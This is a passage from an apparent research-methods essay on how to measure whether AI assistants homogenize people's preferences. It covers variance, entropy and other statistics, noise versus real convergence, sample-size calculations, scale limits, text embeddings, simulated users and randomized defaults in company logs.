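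*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* comes closest to testing AI questions alone. Before a group discussion, 1,173 Americans spent seven minutes answering a neutral AI's questions about a policy, answering similar written questions, or watching an unrelated video. About 30 percent changed their rating on a seven-point scale after the AI's questions, compared with 23 percent after the written questions and 17 percent after the video. By the end of the session, average opinion had moved in the same direction in all three conditions.

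When more people change their minds, their views can become more spread out or less. The study measured convergence only within the three-person discussion groups, so it doesn't settle whether the AI's questions made people more alike. It does show why the choice of baseline matters. People who answered the written questions ended up with slightly more extreme views than people who watched the video. If the population was fairly evenly divided, the written questions would have increased the spread of views, and an AI compared with them could appear to homogenize views without reducing their spread.

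Maier and colleagues measured donations of real money and found no reliable difference in the average amount between people who consulted the chatbot, another person or nobody. They did not test for a difference in spread. The confidence intervals around the three averages are about equally wide, which would suggest similar spreads if each interval came from its own group's variance. But if the researchers pooled the variance across groups, the intervals would look alike even if the spreads differed. Only people who received advice stated an initial donation, so comparing them with people who received none also mixes the effect of advice with the effect of stating an initial amount.

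Market researchers have already used part of the design. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned homeowners to answer questions about windows and doors, either from an AI interviewer that asked follow-up questions or from a fixed list. Both groups then judged the same advertisements and marketing claims, so the data would allow a comparison of how much judgments varied within each group. The study instead compared how much the interviews revealed and how well they predicted people's later answers. Several of the other AI-interview studies listed in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) had no group that answered fixed questions.

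### Which statistic to use

No single number captures everything people mean by becoming more alike.

| Statistic | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Variance ratio | Variance with the assistant divided by variance without it | Camps that become uniform while moving apart |
| Entropy | −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of people choosing each option | How different the options are |
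| Mean pairwise distance | The average difference between two people, over all pairs | Which preferences became more alike |
| Distance between distributions | The smallest average movement that turns one group's answers into the other's | Whether answers narrowed, widened or only shifted |
| Rank correlation with first answers | How closely people keep their original order | A pull that affects everyone equally |

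The variance ratio is the most direct measure for answers such as prices and times, but it can miss a large change. For example, two equally large groups of travellers, one preferring quiet places and the other lively ones, might have averages 2 points apart and a variance of 1 within each group, for a total variance of 2. If an assistant cuts the variance within each group to 0.25 but moves their averages to about 2.65 points apart, the total is still 2 and the ratio is 1, even though each group has lost three quarters of its variance.

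Entropy suits choices without a natural order, such as types of hotel, but it doesn't measure how much the options differ. An even split between two kinds of inn gives 1 bit, and so does an even split between inns and party hotels. The formula can measure variety across people or, as Matz and colleagues used it, within one person's choices, so researchers have to specify which they mean.

Mean pairwise distance can measure differences in preferences that have many parts. For a yes-or-no question, it equals the chance that two randomly chosen people disagree. Across several questions, greater agreement about hotels can cancel out greater disagreement about food, so the average should come with a separate figure for each question.

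A distance between distributions is a poor test of homogenization because it detects nearly any change. If everyone starts the day an hour later, the distance between the old and new distributions of start times is one hour, but the spread hasn't changed.

Rank correlation has the opposite weakness, because it stays at 1 under the simple pull model even as the variance falls. A low correlation with unchanged variance would mean that people had swapped places in the ranking or that their answers were noisy.

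Each measure should also be reported separately for minority groups. Suppose 10 percent of travellers have an average preference 1.5 points away from the majority's, and the variance within each group is 1. The total variance is about 1.20. If the assistant shifts the minority's average to match the majority's, the total falls by only 17 percent, to 1. A study might therefore report a modest narrowing, or fail to detect one, when a whole group's distinctive preference had disappeared. Comparing the two groups' averages would make the loss obvious.

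### Less noise or less difference?

An assistant can make people's answers more alike just by helping them answer carefully. Suppose people's true preferences have a variance of 1, and slips and passing moods add noise with a variance of 0.5 to their answers to an open question, so the observed variance is 1.5. If an assistant only reduces the noise variance to 0.1, the observed variance falls to 1.1. This 27 percent fall looks like homogenization, but people's preferences differ as much as before, and the assistant has measured them more accurately.

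Suppose the assistant also pulls everyone 20 percent of the way toward a common point. The variance that comes from preferences falls to 0.8², or 0.64, and the total variance falls to 0.74.

Asking each person twice in the same way separates the two cases. Each person's answers can be written as p + e₁ and p + e₂, where p is the preference the answers express, including any pull, and e₁ and e₂ are noise. The covariance of the two answers measures how far they vary together across people. If e₁ and e₂ are unrelated, the noise adds nothing to the covariance, which then equals the variance of p.

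| | Open question | Assistant that reduces noise | Assistant that reduces noise and pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance from preferences | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Variance from noise | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Observed variance | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.74 |
| Covariance of two answers | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Correlation of two answers | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The correlation, which survey researchers often report as a sign of reliability, would be misleading here. It rises with both assistants because the noise falls by a larger proportion than the differences between people. A company could truthfully advertise that its assistant makes people's answers more consistent, even if the assistant also makes those answers more alike.

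The method fails if people remember their earlier answers and repeat them. A traveller who wrote "ten o'clock" on a whim and repeats it out of habit repeats her noise along with her preference. If everyone does this, the covariance equals the observed variance, which is 1.5 for the open question and 1.1 for the assistant that only reduces noise, so the assistant again falsely appears to homogenize preferences. If people carry over half of the noise, the covariances are 1.25 and 1.05, so the assistant's is still 16 percent lower.

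Waiting several weeks and wording the questions about the same preference differently both make participants' memory less of a problem. Ghafouri and colleagues use similar repetition to identify ratings with no preference behind them. Researchers should also switch off the assistant's memory, or it may bring up the earlier answer. People's preferences may really change during the wait, which lowers the covariance, but the groups can still be compared as long as preferences change about as much in all of them.

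The researchers can also directly compare the observed variances from the plain page that everyone sees weeks later, because the shared format should add about the same noise in every group. In the example, the variance would be 1.5 in every group if the pull had affected only what people said on the day. If people had adopted the preferences they were pulled toward, the variance in their group would be 1.14 (0.64 plus 0.5). Talking to an assistant might also help people answer more consistently weeks later, so the page should ask about each preference in two ways.

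Noise also makes people with unusual first answers seem to become more ordinary, even if nothing influences them. With the open question's figures, a traveller whose first answer is 3 points above the average will, on average, give a second answer only 2 points above it, because part of her first answer was noise. Researchers studying minorities should therefore compare people who gave unusual first answers with people in the open-question group whose first answers were equally unusual, instead of with their own earlier answers.

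### How many people the experiment needs

Differences in spread are harder to detect than differences in averages. An experiment's power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80 percent. For roughly normal answers from n people, the natural logarithm of the measured variance has a standard error of about √(2/(n − 1)). For the difference between two groups of that size, the standard error is 2/√(n − 1). With the usual 5 percent significance level, 80 percent power requires the true difference to be about 2.8 standard errors. A 20 percent fall in variance changes the logarithm by 0.223, so

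n − 1 = (2.8 × 2 / 0.223)² ≈ 630

The next table repeats the calculation for other effects. Its middle column uses the simple pull model without noise.

| Fall in variance | Pull toward a shared suggestion that would cause it | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2,830 |
| 20% | 11% | 630 |
| 30% | 16% | 250 |
| 50% | 29% | 70 |
| 60% | 37% | 40 |

A pull as strong as the one in the pension-advice experiment would therefore be easy to detect if everyone saw the same suggestion. Weak pulls are harder to detect but could still matter if the same assistant advises millions of people.

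By the same formula, the self-reflection study had enough people to detect a fall of about 25 percent in the variance of individual opinions measured just before the discussions. The two interview groups that Deng and colleagues compared were large enough to detect a fall of about 37 percent. Researchers could start by reanalysing such data, which would not require recruiting new participants.

The four-group experiment needs about 2,520 people in total to detect a 20 percent drop in variance from one group to another. If a third of them don't return weeks later, it needs 3,780 at the start. Testing whether giving a first answer protects people from the assistant's effect takes far more people. If the assistant cut variance by 20 percent among people who gave no first answer and had no effect on the others, reliably detecting that difference would take about 2,520 people in each group.

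These figures also depend on the answers being roughly normally distributed, but room prices, for instance, often include a few very high values. Kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and is 3 for a normal distribution. If it were 6, the experiment would need about 1,580 people per group to detect the same 20 percent fall, and the standard test for comparing variances would too often find a difference where there is none.

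### Scales with too little room

A yes-or-no question, like the top of a five-point scale, can make a change in the average look like a loss of variety. Suppose half of all travellers would pay extra for a garden view, and an assistant increases everyone's interest by the same amount, so that 80 percent would now pay. The chance that two randomly chosen travellers give different answers falls from 50 to 32 percent, even though travellers' interest in the view varies as much as before.

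Conlon and Schwardmann checked for this problem. Three of their 30 tasks offered only two choices. When they replaced those choices with people's certainty about which option was better, the estimated convergence fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations, so the two-choice tasks accounted for a good part of the original figure, but not all of it. Among the other tasks, convergence was not reliably related to how close people's answers were to the end of the scale. For the weekend experiment, asking how much extra someone would pay would be better than asking whether she would pay at all.

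### When the answers are text

Open answers avoid the limits of a scale, but researchers need a way to compare them. Embeddings are convenient for this, but they can make a difference in style look like a difference in preference. *More Is Not More* (2026), a paper on the diversity of simulated opinions, warns that the distance between two embeddings may reflect framing or supporting detail as well as a different view.

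*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) shows how much two measures can differ. It compared people's and language models' answers to a question about how drone operators should handle personal data. A typical model answer covered four themes, while a typical human answer covered one. But the models' answers were more similar to one another, with an average embedding similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.35 for people's. The models' answers were also more than twice as long, which may have affected the scores. Some of the difference was in substance, since 30 percent of people wanted their data deleted and only 11 percent of the models' answers included this request. Counting the requests in answers is slower than calculating embeddings, but it relates directly to preferences.

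Researchers can also collect a numerical rating alongside the text. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 and explained their view in bullet points and a full paragraph. If the texts in an experiment became more alike but the ratings did not, the assistant probably changed the wording more than the opinions.

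People's first answers need to be in the same format as their final ones. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) compared how varied different groups' finished stories were, adjusting for how varied their outlines had been before they had access to AI. It treats the adjusted result only as a rough check, because similarity scores for outlines and stories may not be comparable. The same problem would arise in comparing a traveller's quick notes with the polished request that an assistant helps her write.

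### Why simulated users can't replace people

Testing thousands of simulated travellers would cost little, but simulated people tend to vary less than real ones. In *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), language models filled in a questionnaire about exercise on behalf of 19 people who had already completed it. The models' answers varied less than the people's, though giving the models each person's interview transcript increased the variety for some of them. The sample is tiny, but the result agrees with what Kirk and colleagues found when GPT-4o stood in for chatbot users.

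A baseline that is too narrow can reverse the result of an experiment. Suppose real travellers' answers to an open question have a variance of 1, simulated travellers' answers have a variance of 0.5, and an assistant reduces the variance of the real travellers' answers to 0.7. A company that compared its users with the simulation would conclude that the assistant had increased variance by 40 percent, when the assistant had in fact reduced it by 30 percent.

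Simulating every group would avoid that mismatch, but simulated users might not respond to suggestions as people do. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that models' judgments depend on how the question is asked and which model answers it, and recommends checking them against people's. Deng and colleagues simulated the people they interviewed and found that the simulations reasoned more deliberately, while the people relied more on quick reactions. A simulated traveller could therefore resist a default that a real traveller would keep without noticing. Simulations are more useful for finding faults in the questions before researchers recruit anyone.

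### What a company could learn from its logs

A company with millions of users can measure homogenization without recruiting participants, but it can't do so from its ordinary logs. If its assistant always suggests starting at eight and most accepted plans start at about eight, the company can't tell whether users like early mornings or just didn't change the time.

The company could measure the default's pull by randomizing the default for a small share of users. Suppose the average start time is 8:42 when the default is 8:00 and 9:18 when it is 10:00. Moving the default by two hours moves the average by 36 minutes, so the pull is 30 percent. If everyone responds equally to the default, the company can also estimate the variance it would see without one by dividing the variance among users who saw the same time by 0.7², or 0.49. Because people's responses differ, some users should get a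 blank field as a check.

With 10,000 users seeing the usual default and 10,000 seeing a blank field, the company could detect a fall in variance as small as about 5 percent. Within a minority that makes up a twentieth of its users, it could detect a fall as small as about 22 percent, again assuming roughly normally distributed answers. Academic researchers can seldom afford samples of this size.

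Random defaults would also improve forecasts of systems the company hasn't released yet. Carroll and colleagues are more hopeful about predicting preference shifts when the records of past recommendations come from many recommenders. If an assistant has only suggested eight o'clock, its logs contain little information about what people would do if it suggested ten.

Logs record what people accept, which may not be what they want. To test whether users' preferences have changed, the company could randomly vary how long users see the same default, then remove it for everyone and observe what they choose. It could also ask a random sample of users what they prefer on a page with no default. Any randomly assigned times of day should stay within a range that does users little harm, since some people will keep whatever time they are given and have to get up for it.
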